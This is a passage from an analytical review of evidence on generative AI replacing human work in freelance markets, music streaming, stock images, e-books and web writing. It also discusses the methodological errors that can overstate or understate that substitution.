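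One freelancer, who does social media marketing, told Hasan that clients offer her less and explain, "I can do this with AI, too." This can lower her pay even if the client doesn't use AI or is wrong about what it can do. Another said that freelancers he knew had once refused to design a logo for under five dollars and now charged one to three, though he blamed inexperienced newcomers more than AI.

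A count of contracts would miss income lost to lower prices. If a designer makes 20 logos a month at $5 each and then 20 at $2, she has the same number of contracts but 60% less income. Only three of Hasan's 30 interviewees directly described pressure on prices, and most of the 30 were young students he found through personal networks and Facebook groups. The interviews therefore show how prices can fall, but not how often they do.

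### Categories that grow and work that AI adds

Some clients want more from freelancers because of AI. In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, which compares what people do with ChatGPT to what clients ask freelancers to do. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort about 37,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's job categories. Content writing made up 14.5% of the conversations and 1.3% of Upwork's job posts. Video and animation made up 1% of conversations and 10% of posts.

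For each of 63 categories of work, one study divided the category's share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023, then checked whether its share of posts had grown or shrunk. The results were consistent with substitution in 43 categories, meaning that a high ratio went with a shrinking share of posts or a low ratio with a growing one. About half the categories would fit this pattern if the ratio and the change in share were unrelated. Over two years, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall, while posts for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the whole marketplace.

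The measures of ChatGPT use and later growth both divide by a category's share of posts in early 2023. If a category had unusually few posts then, both measures would be too high. That error would hide substitution, so it can't explain the pattern.

The other 20 categories don't fit this pattern. Six gained share although people used ChatGPT heavily for them, possibly because ChatGPT complemented freelancers' work, and 14 lost share although people rarely used ChatGPT for them. Chin and colleagues say that the comparison can't show cause. It also measures only shares, and a category can gain share while losing jobs if the whole marketplace shrinks.

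Newer figures in the same report show that web development's share of Upwork's posts fell by two percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the largest fall of any category. This fits the idea that AI has now passed the inflection point for web developers. But mobile development's share rose by 2.3 points, even though coding tools should help clients build phone apps too.

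Chin and colleagues also looked at posts in which the client wants AI skills, requires AI tools or needs someone to improve AI output. Compared with other posts in the same category and month, these had fixed budgets about 52% higher, and freelancers worked 41% more hours on them in the first 90 days. Hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, so the extra money mostly pays for more work.

Bigger projects are real demand for human work, but they don't mean that clients spend more in total. For example, a client who used to buy a script, a voice recording and a video edit as separate $100 projects might now pay one freelancer $250 to do all three with AI tools. The average project budget would rise from $100 to $250, but freelancers would earn $50 less in total.

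Some of the added work is repairing AI output. A web developer in Kenya told Latif that clients who had tried AI for writing found quality problems and came back for someone to edit it. A developer in Bangladesh told Hasan that clients often build "60 to 70%" of a software project with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior person to finish it. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, cites a Guardian finding that listings for cleaning up AI output have risen by 87%, along with freelancers' complaints that clients offer little pay for the work. We can't tell how much of the lost work this replaces without knowing the number of listings before the rise. If 1,000 writing jobs disappeared and cleanup jobs rose from 100 to 187, the new jobs would offset less than a tenth of the loss.

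Fiverr lowered its financial forecast in July 2026 and is shifting its focus to complex projects, according to Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026).

### Following the buyers' money

Data from freelance platforms can show that a client has stopped posting jobs, but not what the client did instead. Ramp's records can show more, because companies use its cards and payment software to buy from both freelance marketplaces and AI companies. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026), Ramp's director of applied science, followed the same firms' spending from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025.

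One study included firms that had spent money on a freelance marketplace, such as Upwork, Fiverr or Toptal, in both of the first two quarters of 2022. Of every $100 that the firms spent in late 2021, 66 cents went to the marketplaces and nothing to OpenAI or Anthropic. By the third quarter of 2025, 14 cents went to the marketplaces and $2.85 to the two AI companies.

More than half of the firms that used freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. Some would have stopped without AI, because many businesses hire a freelancer for one project and never need another. Judging the figure requires knowing how many buyers from 2018 had stopped by 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

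Stevens reasoned that firms that relied most on freelancers had the most to gain from trying AI. For his main estimate, he divided firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022. By late 2025, that share had fallen by 15 percentage points more in the top group than in the bottom one. The share that went to AI had risen by 0.8 points more, and the rise had started earlier.

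Stevens then divided the change in AI spending by the change in marketplace spending. In the top group, each $1 drop in spending on freelancers came with a $0.03 rise in spending on AI. In the next group the rise was $0.30, and Stevens thinks the true figure is between the two. He describes the saving in the top group as 20 to 25 times, but $0.03 on the dollar would be 33 times. The two changes he reports, 0.8 and 15, imply about $0.05.

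Whichever figure is right, three or five cents of AI may not buy what a dollar of freelance work used to buy. Suppose a shop paid a freelancer $1,000 a month for 20 blog posts. It now pays $30 for AI, and an employee who earns $30 an hour spends ten hours prompting and correcting it to produce 15 posts. Ramp's data would show a 97% drop in spending. With the employee's time included, the cost per post falls only 56%, from $50 to $22, and the shop gets five fewer posts. Stevens acknowledges that he can't observe such internal costs, including the cost of any engineers a firm hires to run AI systems. He also left out AI from Google, Microsoft and Meta because he couldn't separate it from the other things these companies sell.

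The estimate could also be wrong about freelancers because it measures shares of spending, and a firm's marketplace share can fall when its total spending grows. For example, a startup might spend $100,000 a quarter, including $20,000 on freelancers, and three years later spend $400,000 a quarter, including the same $20,000 on freelancers and $3,200 on AI. Its marketplace share would have fallen by 15 points and its AI share risen by 0.8 points, which matches Stevens's estimate for the top group, even though its spending on freelancers hadn't changed. Total spending on the marketplaces apparently kept growing until about the middle of 2024, so firms' growth probably explains some of the fall in share. It can't explain the period since then, when total marketplace spending has been shrinking.

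Selecting firms by one quarter's spending creates a similar problem. Some firms were in the top group because they had an unusually large freelance project in the spring of 2022, and their marketplace share would have dropped once it ended. Stevens notes that the top group's share was higher in late 2021 than in the two quarters he used as a baseline, which suggests it was falling before ChatGPT came out.

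Even so, Ramp's data are better evidence of substitution than a count of job posts, because they show that the firms that had relied most on freelancers also turned to AI earliest and most. They also show that freelancers can lose most of their market even if only a small part of firms' AI use replaces them. Marketplaces' share of firms' spending fell by nearly four fifths, a loss of 52 cents per $100 spent. At Stevens's rates of $0.03 to $0.30 of AI per dollar of freelance work, replacing all of that would take between 2 and 16 cents of AI, at most about 6% of the $2.85 per $100 that firms now spend on it.

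## Markets where AI-made and human-made works are sold side by side

Unlike a logo that a freelancer designs for one client, a photograph, novel or song is offered to anyone who wants it. AI-made works now appear next to human-made ones on many of the sites that sell or stream them. The share of works that are AI-made is a poor measure of substitution on its own, because an AI-made song that nobody plays takes no listeners from a musician. Researchers need to compare that share with what people read, hear or buy.

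### Music

Since the beginning of 2025, the French streaming service Deezer has used software to detect songs made entirely by AI. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) gives the company's latest figures. The table adds earlier figures from Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* and Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*.

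| | AI-made songs uploaded per day | Share of all uploads | Share of all streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over 30,000 | 28% | About 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1% to 3% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1% to 3% |

Many streams of AI-made songs had no human listener. Fraudsters upload songs and have software play them to collect royalties. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI-made songs in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of all streams. If AI-made songs get 2% of streams and 85% of those are fake, people listening to AI-made songs account for 0.3% of all streams. The fake streams don't replace any listening, but they would take money from musicians if Deezer counted them when calculating royalties.

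AI songs make up half of uploads to Deezer but only 0.3% of streams, a comparison that makes them look less popular than they are. Uploads are all new, while streams are spread over the whole catalogue, including decades of old hits, so new human-made songs also get a small share. Deezer also keeps AI songs out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Deezer did this to see how many people would listen to them without being steered to them. On a service that recommended AI songs, their share of streams could be much larger.

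*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-made song in their playlists. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. Very few AI songs are needed to produce the 57% figure, because it counts people rather than songs. If everyone had 500 songs and each song had the same chance of being AI-made, one AI song in 600 would be enough. The true share of AI songs would be higher if some people collect a lot of them.

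### Stock images

Deezer's figures can't show what people would have listened to without AI music. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) has a comparison group. It studies one of the largest stock-image websites, where businesses and journalists license ready-made pictures. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and all images cost the same, so AI images couldn't attract buyers by being cheaper.

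In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI-made images, and it began doing so about six months later. Sellers had to label any image made even partly with AI, and buyers could see the labels. The site checks uploads with people and software and suspends sellers who lie. For legal reasons it barred AI-made images of real brands. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare 1,445 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks, in a difference-in-differences design.

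The estimates changed substantially between the 2025 draft and the version that Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, presented a year later:

| Monthly change relative to brand searches | 2025 draft | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New non-AI images | −20% | −15% |
| Active sellers | +89% | +47% |
| Active sellers of non-AI images | −22% | −29% |
| Sales of all images | +48% | +82% |
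| Sales of non-AI images | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 column converts the draft's logarithms into percentages. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) gives the rise in sales as 39%, which is the unconverted logarithm.

These figures give rough estimates of the displacement rate and the market loss. If the site would have sold 100 images a month without AI, then on the 2026 figures it sells 182, of which 72 are non-AI and 110 are AI-made. The market loss for non-AI images is 28%, and the displacement rate is about 25%, since 28 lost sales are set against 110 AI sales. The 2025 figures give a displacement rate of about 40%. Most sales of AI images were apparently extra, but human-made images still lost more than a quarter of their sales.

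The estimate is rough because the percentages are averages over search terms, so a rare term counts as much as a popular one. Goldberg and Lam also could see only whether an image had ever sold, not how often. If a popular photograph now sells twice instead of ten times, their measure doesn't change.

The number of people who lost income is harder to determine, because a photographer who switches to AI counts as one fewer seller of non-AI images and one more seller of AI images, even if she earns more than before. In the 2026 version of the paper, non-AI sales and the number of non-AI sellers fell by almost the same percentage, so people who kept selling human-made images sold about as many on average as before. The quality of new non-AI images rose slightly, which leads Goldberg and Lam to think the weaker sellers left.

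Buyers probably gained, since they licensed many more images at the same price and had more variety to choose from. The evidence that the images were better is weaker, because Goldberg and Lam measured quality by predicted sales, using a model trained on sales from before AI images arrived. Their measure therefore favors images that resemble what used to sell. The many new images may also have made good human-made ones harder to find. In the 2025 draft, the chance that a new non-AI image sold fell by about 6 percentage points in ordinary searches, where 24% of new images had sold before AI images arrived.

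In the six months after the announcement, the number of non-AI sellers fell by 16% relative to the brand searches, and sales of their images fell by 13%, even though the site had barely any AI images to sell. Some sellers may have left because they expected to lose out to AI images. Or some buyers may have begun making their own pictures with tools like Midjourney, which would also be substitution, but not by images on this site. Goldberg and Lam consider the second explanation less likely, because buyers come to the site partly for images that are legally safe to use.

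Human illustrators on Pixiv, a large site for anime- and manga-style art, also posted significantly less after a prominent image generator launched. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) report this in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, which followed creators who did not adopt AI as a main tool. Comic artists were less affected, since a comic needs the same style from one picture to the next. The fall was larger among illustrators who drew characters from franchises, such as Pokémon, that attracted more AI pictures. A general loss of interest in Pixiv wouldn't easily explain that pattern.

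### Books

According to Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing*, Bill Johns has 445 books for sale on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT, and some have never sold a copy. Books like his have affected the number of titles on sale far more than what people read.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that new e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month between 2020 and mid-2022 to more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. They ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-written. The share in which it detected AI text was close to zero through 2022 and passed 60% during 2025. This rise matches the growth in releases so closely that AI probably accounts for most of that growth.

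Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel estimated sales from the number of reader ratings, which tracks sales closely. They adjusted it to estimate how many ratings each book would have six years after release. AI books get about 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. Much of the gap exists because authors who use AI tend to get fewer ratings on their other books too. In eight narrow categories, AI books published in 2023 got 89% fewer ratings than other books, but only about 35% fewer than other books by the same author. More than 40% of releases by authors who started after 2022 contain AI text, compared with about 10% for established authors.

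Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised the value readers got from new releases by 0.4% in 2023 and 7.2% in 2025. They calculate this by removing every AI book and assuming that human authors would otherwise have published the same books. This probably overstates the gain, because some authors who used AI would have written something without it.

The model behind this estimate also contains an assumption about displacement. If people spend only a small part of their possible reading on new books, the gain is approximately

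gain = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)^(1 − σ) − 1

Here *s* is the share of new-book reading that goes to AI books, and σ describes how closely books compete with one another. At σ = 0, a new book draws readers from other books no more than from any other pastime. Near σ = 1, almost all its readers come from other books. Reimers and Waldfogel tried three values of σ, and all three results imply that *s* was about 12% in 2025. The last two columns of the table follow from that share.

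| σ | Gain to readers in 2025 | Readers lost by human-written books | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8% | 3% | 24% |
| 0.443 (main estimate) | 7.2% | 5% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 3.2% | 9% | 74% |

The displacement rate is nearly equal to σ, which Reimers and Waldfogel took from their earlier research on book sales. The 7.2% gain therefore depends on an assumption about how many readers AI books take from human-written ones, which the study doesn't measure directly.

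The paper offers two indirect signs that human authors have not lost much. The average number of ratings for human-written books stayed about the same from 2020 to 2025, and authors who had published before ChatGPT released more books from 2024 onwards. A newer version, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, also finds that these authors' output of non-AI books held steady. But steady output doesn't show that they earned as much from their books as before.

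*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines sales figures with AI detection on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. Book authors withdrew this study from their case against OpenAI. Novels with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of titles and 12.1% of sales. Their share of sales had reached about 20% by the second quarter of 2026, and one of them sold 80,431 copies. Novels with a little AI text made up 17.1% of titles and 16.2% of sales, so they sold roughly in proportion to their number.

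The study's catalogue grew 38-fold while quarterly revenue grew only ninefold. Most of that contrast comes from how the sample was built. It contains no books from before 2023, so the catalogue starts almost empty and would have grown 13-fold over the 13 quarters even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter. Older books also sell less, which lowers revenue per title as the sample ages.

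A fairer comparison uses each book's sales in the first 90 days after release. By that measure, novels without AI text released in 2025 earned less than those released in 2023 in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where revenue per human-written novel rose 35%. AI books had reached that genre last and spread least there. This pattern is consistent with AI books replacing human-written ones, but the comparison covers only eight genres, and revenue rose in 2024 before it fell.

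Both studies can be right. Reimers and Waldfogel measured the typical book across all 30 of Amazon's categories, while revenue in genre fiction depends heavily on a few bestsellers. Readers of romance and crime series may also accept a substitute more easily than readers of history.

### Text on the web

Two measurements of AI text on the web gave different figures, but they counted different things. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* reports that the marketing agency Graphite found about half of new online articles to be mainly AI-generated. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 9% of the English-language pages it sampled in June 2026. Both took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

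Pew sampled pages that were online in June 2026, many of them written before ChatGPT existed. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was about 34%, compared with 9% for the whole sample. This suggests that only about a quarter of the sampled pages were that recent (0.09 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.26).

Graphite looked only at articles and listicles (articles written as lists) of at least 100 words. The AI share among new ones was 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, and it has stayed close to half since early 2025. Pew's 34% is an average over that whole rise. If the share rose evenly between Graphite's figures and the same number of articles appeared each month, Graphite's average since ChatGPT's release would be just under 40%. The small remaining gap probably comes from the kinds of page included, since Pew also counted pages such as home pages and official notices.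 About 10% of .com pages showed signs of AI, ten times the rate on .gov and .edu pages.

Neither figure shows how many human-written articles have disappeared. Suppose people published 100 articles a day before ChatGPT. If they still publish 100 and AI adds another 100, the AI share is 50%, but AI has replaced none of the human articles. The share is also 50% if people now publish 50 and AI publishes 50, but in that case half the human articles are gone. Graphite's plateau is consistent with either case. The crawl data also don't measure readership, so an article that nobody opens counts as much as one with a million visits.

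### How far to trust AI detectors

Apart from the stock-image study, which had labels, these shares depend on software that guesses. The share a detector reports is

reported share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

If a detector catches 97% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, Pew's overall figure of 9% implies a true share of about 8.3%, so false positives barely affect it. They could, however, account for the entire 1% reported for government and university pages. For books, Reimers and Waldfogel found a near-zero AI share before 2022, which shows that Pangram rarely flags human-written books by mistake.

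Missed AI text is a bigger problem, and the misses aren't random. Detectors easily catch generic machine prose but may miss text that someone has worked to disguise. Books containing disguised text then count as human-written, and if they sell better than average, the studies understate sales of AI books and overstate sales of human ones. Checking only a 1,000-word preview also misses AI text in later chapters. Many writers now use AI only to outline or polish their work, and researchers have to decide whether to count those books as AI-made.

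### What readers prefer when they don't know the source

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested whether AI could match trained writers. Graduates of leading American creative writing programmes and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Two groups of readers, 28 people with creative writing degrees and 516 college-educated members of the public, saw a human passage and an AI passage on the same brief and chose the better one without knowing which was which.

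In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got only instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 of the authors. The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage. The figures for prompted models are converted from the published odds ratios.

| | Trained readers: style | Trained readers: quality | General readers: style | General readers: quality |
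|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

Trained readers strongly preferred the human writing until the researchers fine-tuned the model, while general readers slightly preferred the quality of the AI writing even before that. Fine-tuning also made the AI writing harder to detect, with the detector Pangram flagging 97% of the passages produced by prompting alone but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The models date from 2024, and later ones may require less fine-tuning.

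Fine-tuning a model and generating enough text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the human writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. The $81 does not include the work of turning separate passages into a coherent book.

The experiment removes one reason to think human writers are safe from replacement, namely that readers would notice worse prose. This matters most where buyers don't know how a work was made. Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text but doesn't tell shoppers, so a reader choosing an unfamiliar thriller is in nearly the same position as the experiment's participants.

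But choosing between two free passages differs from buying a book. Participants had to pick one, while a shopper can decide to buy nothing. Shoppers also choose by author, cover, price and reviews, and readers can't tell from 450 words whether a story holds up for 300 pages. The human passages were also imitations, so a reader who prefers an AI's imitation of Han Kang to a graduate's may still buy Han Kang's next novel. The result is more directly relevant to lesser-known writers who work in a popular style.

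Knowing whether a work was made by AI or by a person could make people more or less likely to choose it. Buyers of stock images saw the AI labels and bought the images anyway, perhaps because a picture for a company blog only has to fit the topic. In the Deezer survey, 41% of streaming users said they wanted to filter out fully AI-made music. In an earlier survey for Deezer, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. Yet genuine plays of AI songs are probably under 1% of all streams on Deezer, where listeners have to find those songs for themselves.

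## Other causes that can look like substitution

Demand for freelance writers and illustrators fell after generative AI arrived in 2022, as did activity on Stack Overflow. But interest rates also rose steeply that year, the pandemic boom in online work ended, and Stack Overflow had been shrinking since 2014. A study that attributes the whole loss to AI will overstate substitution. Other errors understate it, such as when disguised bots make a site look busy after its readers have left. Researchers can usually predict the direction of each error and can test for most of them.

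### Decline that began before AI

A website's posts might already be falling by 10% a year before a chatbot's release. If they then fall by 25% in the year after the release, from 100 a day to 75, while posts on a comparison site stay flat, difference-in-differences would put the loss from the chatbot at 25%. But if the earlier trend had continued, the website would have had 90 posts a day without the chatbot, so the chatbot reduced posts by 15 a day, or about 17%. The comparison doesn't correct for the earlier decline because the comparison site wasn't declining. Ignoring an earlier trend overstates the loss if posts were already falling and understates it if they were growing.

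The 17% estimate is correct only if posts would have kept falling by 10% a year. If the decline would have sped up to 15% without the chatbot, the loss is 10 of an expected 85, or 12%. This uncertainty matters less for Stack Overflow, because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in their first study that posting fell as much in the six months after ChatGPT's release as it had in more than five years of the site's earlier slowdown.

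Researchers usually check for an earlier trend by testing whether the two groups moved together before the release. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) warns that even small departures from this pattern can cause substantial bias, and that relying on studies that passed the test makes the bias worse. For example, a site might be losing 5 posts a month, with true counts of 100, 95 and 90 before a chatbot's release and 85 after it. If chance adds 8 posts in the third month, the researcher sees 100, 95 and 98, which looks roughly flat. The site passes the test, and its count then appears to fall by 13 after the release instead of the usual 5.

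A more demanding check is to repeat the calculation at earlier dates, as Ibrahim and Zaki did for Reddit. They found that curiosity communities had been shrinking by 18% a year relative to hobby communities, while emotional support communities had been growing by about 11%. Comparing curiosity communities with support communities would therefore have shown a loss of about 26% in an average year before ChatGPT existed. Advice communities showed almost no drift relative to hobby communities, so Ibrahim and Zaki base their main result on that comparison. The check requires several years of earlier records, so it can be done for public websites but not with chatbot companies' data.

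### Comparison groups that AI also changes

AI can also move work into the category that researchers use as a comparison. In this invented case, ten clients who would have ordered an article let a chatbot write it and spend the money on a video instead:

| | Writing jobs | Video jobs (comparison) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 100 |
| With AI | 90 | 110 |

If writing and video each start with 100 freelance jobs and 10 move from writing to video, writing loses 10% of its jobs, while freelancers as a whole lose none. A study that uses video as its comparison would report an 18% loss for writing (90 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.82). It would count each moved job twice, once as a loss to writing and once as growth that writing should have matched.

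A study understates substitution if AI also takes work from the comparison group. If writing and video each start with 100 jobs, and AI takes 10 from writing and 5 from video, the estimated loss in writing is about 5% (90 ÷ 95 ≈ 0.95), about half the true loss of 10%.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, treat movement between affected and comparison markets as the main difficulty in studying freelancers. They sorted 1.6 million jobs on a large platform into 1,083 small markets by the skills clients asked for, and classed 917 as closely related to what language models can do. Only about 166 were left for comparison, so even a modest migration of freelancers out of the 917 could greatly change conditions in the comparison markets. In the affected markets, job posts fell by about 20% relative to the others and bids by only about 15%, so more freelancers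 competed for each job.

Job posts are a safer measure than bids, since clients post when they need something while freelancers can bid anywhere. Liu and colleagues followed the 132,260 freelancers who bid both before and after ChatGPT's release. These freelancers shifted their bids towards programming, and the shift was larger for those who had mostly bid in affected markets. A study comparing writers' earnings with programmers' could therefore understate the damage to writers, because former writers would be pushing down pay in programming. This test tracks only workers, so it doesn't show whether jobs moved too. To find out, researchers need to check whether the comparison category suddenly grew faster than its past trend.

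A difference-in-differences study can also miss an effect that reaches everyone. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which studies a tool that writes cover letters, separates the estimate into two parts:

estimate = effect of having the tool + (market-wide effect on users − market-wide effect on non-users)

If employers stop trusting well-written letters because so many come from AI, users and non-users of the tool lose equally. The bracket is then zero, and the estimate doesn't include the loss. The researchers argue that the bracket is small in their case because both groups had written similarly tailored letters and received similar numbers of replies before the tool arrived. If they are right, their estimate is close to the benefit of having the tool in a market that AI has already changed, but it doesn't measure how much AI changed the market.

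### Other events in the same months

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates about eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates lead many companies to cut spending, including on writing, design and code that AI can also produce. A study that dates AI's effect from November 2022 counts those cuts as substitution unless higher rates affected the comparison group equally. Researchers have tested for this problem mainly with data on ordinary jobs, but the freelance studies cover the same months and have the same weakness.

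Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year, before AI could plausibly have had an effect. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that the gap between more and less exposed occupations opened before 2022 and stopped widening after 2023.

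Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used American unemployment benefit records from 2015 to October 2025. AI exposure seemed to have a large effect on unemployment after ChatGPT's release when they left interest rates out of their model, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when they allowed rates to affect exposed occupations differently. This is a good reason not to treat ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a clean dividing line. It is weaker evidence that AI had no effect, because interest rates and AI use both rose in 2022 and 2023, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. Benefit records also miss many new graduates, who may never have held a job that entitles them to claim.

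The end of the pandemic boom can also look like substitution. In 2020 and 2021, unemployment risk in occupations exposed to AI was unusually low relative to other occupations, probably because people could do these jobs from home. That advantage shrank quickly from early 2022. A researcher who treats 2021 as a normal year will mistake the return to normal for losses to AI, so the baseline should start before 2020.

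Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, dispute the interest-rate explanation. They found that occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by more than average, whether or not the jobs were sensitive to rates. However, the sensitivity estimates cover workers of all ages, and young workers may react differently.

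Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared more and less exposed young workers within the same firm at the same time, which removes the effect of anything that applies to the whole firm, such as a hiring freeze. With this control, the decline among exposed workers aged 22 to 25 became significant only in 2024, and it reached about 16% by October 2025. They concede that other causes explain at least part of the earlier decline.

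*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed industries fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. It estimates that interest-rate shocks might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, which would leave about 9 of the 12 points to other causes. The shocks don't explain why hiring dropped so quickly at the release. The paper also finds some signs that the trend had already changed around the start of the pandemic. Together, these studies suggest that rates and the end of the boom explain much of the decline in 2022 and 2023 but little of the decline among young workers since.

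*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* removes part of the interest-rate problem by looking within industries. Its basic measure is the average AI exposure of advertised jobs:

average exposure = sum over job types of (share of advertisements × exposure of that job type)

Employers can change either the mix of jobs or the tasks in each job. Finance and information companies employ many exposed workers and may be sensitive to interest rates, so a slump there would lower average exposure even if AI had no effect. The researchers repeated the calculation within each industry, holding industry weights fixed. The shift away from exposed jobs became smaller but didn't disappear, and the change in tasks stayed about the same. However, the baseline is 2021, so some of the remaining shift may reflect the end of the pandemic boom.

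Changes at particular websites and search engines can also look like substitution. In the summer of 2023, many Reddit communities restricted posting to protest new charges for access to Reddit's data. Posts in advice communities jumped by about 40% relative to hobby communities, which is not plausibly an effect of ChatGPT. Ibrahim and Zaki ended their main comparison in May 2023, which excluded the protest. A similar jump followed in early 2024, after Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit but before it launched AI Overviews. If Google also began to show Reddit more prominently, publishers lower down the page would have lost visits, and researchers using a before-and-after comparison could wrongly attribute that loss to AI. Agarwal and Sen's experiment avoids this problem because any change in Google's ranking affected both groups.

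### What the records miscount

Bots can hide a loss of readers. In a July 2025 presentation, the Wikimedia Foundation estimated that bots made 35% of Wikipedia's pageviews. The foundation saw the 8% fall in human visits only after it improved its bot filter. But the chart Computing published shows corrected figures only from April 2025. If the 2024 figures still include bots that the new filter would have caught, the true fall is smaller than 8%.

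Logs can also count the same event twice. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, studied four weeks of traffic to their own site, Glasp, which publishes summaries of YouTube videos. When ChatGPT fetches a page for a user, the request carries the name ChatGPT-User. Cloudflare, which handles the site's traffic, could not verify 51% of the requests that used this name. Nearly all of the unverified requests came from the same network as the verified ones, and the daily counts of the two groups matched almost one for one. Watanabe and Nakayashiki conclude that the unverified requests are probably duplicate records of the same fetches.

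The site received 0.81 visits from ChatGPT for each verified fetch. Counting every request instead would have given about 0.40. The 0.81 figure leaves out visitors whom the site's anti-bot check stopped. The ratio also rose from 0.31 in the first three days to 0.88 afterwards, perhaps because the researchers lost some of the early records. It is not a conversion rate, because about two thirds of the visits from AI assistants went to pages that ChatGPT had not fetched during those weeks.

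The result comes from one unusual site whose owners ran the study, so it can't represent newspapers. Still, 0.81 visits per fetch is far more than the one visit per 1,500 pages that Cloudflare reported for OpenAI in 2025. Cloudflare's figure also covers pages that OpenAI collects for training and search.

On public forums, AI-written posts can hide a fall in human ones. To turn their detector's scores into a share of AI-written posts, Ibrahim and Zaki had four AI models write posts under real Reddit titles. The machine-written posts scored between 1.56 and 2.48 points higher than human posts, depending on the model. Real posts in advice communities rose by 0.053 points relative to hobby communities, so the AI share rose by

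0.053 ÷ 2.48 ≈ 2% to 0.053 ÷ 1.56 ≈ 3%

This method compares averages, so a detector that mislabels some human writing as AI-written doesn't bias the result if it does so equally in both periods. Comments showed no relative rise, but neither detector could reliably recognise replies written by two of the four models, so AI-written answers could have spread undetected.

Work can also leave a platform without disappearing. A client who found a translator on Upwork may start paying her directly, and a programmer may ask a question in a private chat group instead of on Stack Overflow. The platform records a loss in both cases, which overstates substitution. Stevens's data from Ramp don't settle this, because a firm that switches from paying a freelancer through a marketplace to paying by bank transfer looks in the data like one that has stopped buying freelance work. The best test would use records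 of workers' whole income. Studies of Danish government records, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review in *AI and jobs*, found effects of less than 1% on workers' earnings, but they don't single out freelancers.

### Substitution that the records miss

A contract still counts as human work even if the freelancer has a chatbot do it. Suppose a copywriter delivers 20 articles a month, which used to take her 60 hours and now take 15. Her contracts and income haven't changed, but AI has replaced most of her writing. Contract counts therefore understate substitution. In some experiments, much of the gain for inexperienced workers may come from what the review calls "passive pasting", where people hand in AI output unchanged. Running an AI detector over the finished work, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did with novels, would reveal some of this hidden substitution, but freelance platforms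 rarely give researchers the files that clients receive.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* attributes 39.5% of the change in AI exposure since the third quarter of 2023 to changes in the tasks of comparable jobs. A count of vacancies would miss these changes. But an advertisement may stop mentioning a task because AI now does it or because the employer reworded the text, so the 39.5% doesn't measure substitution.

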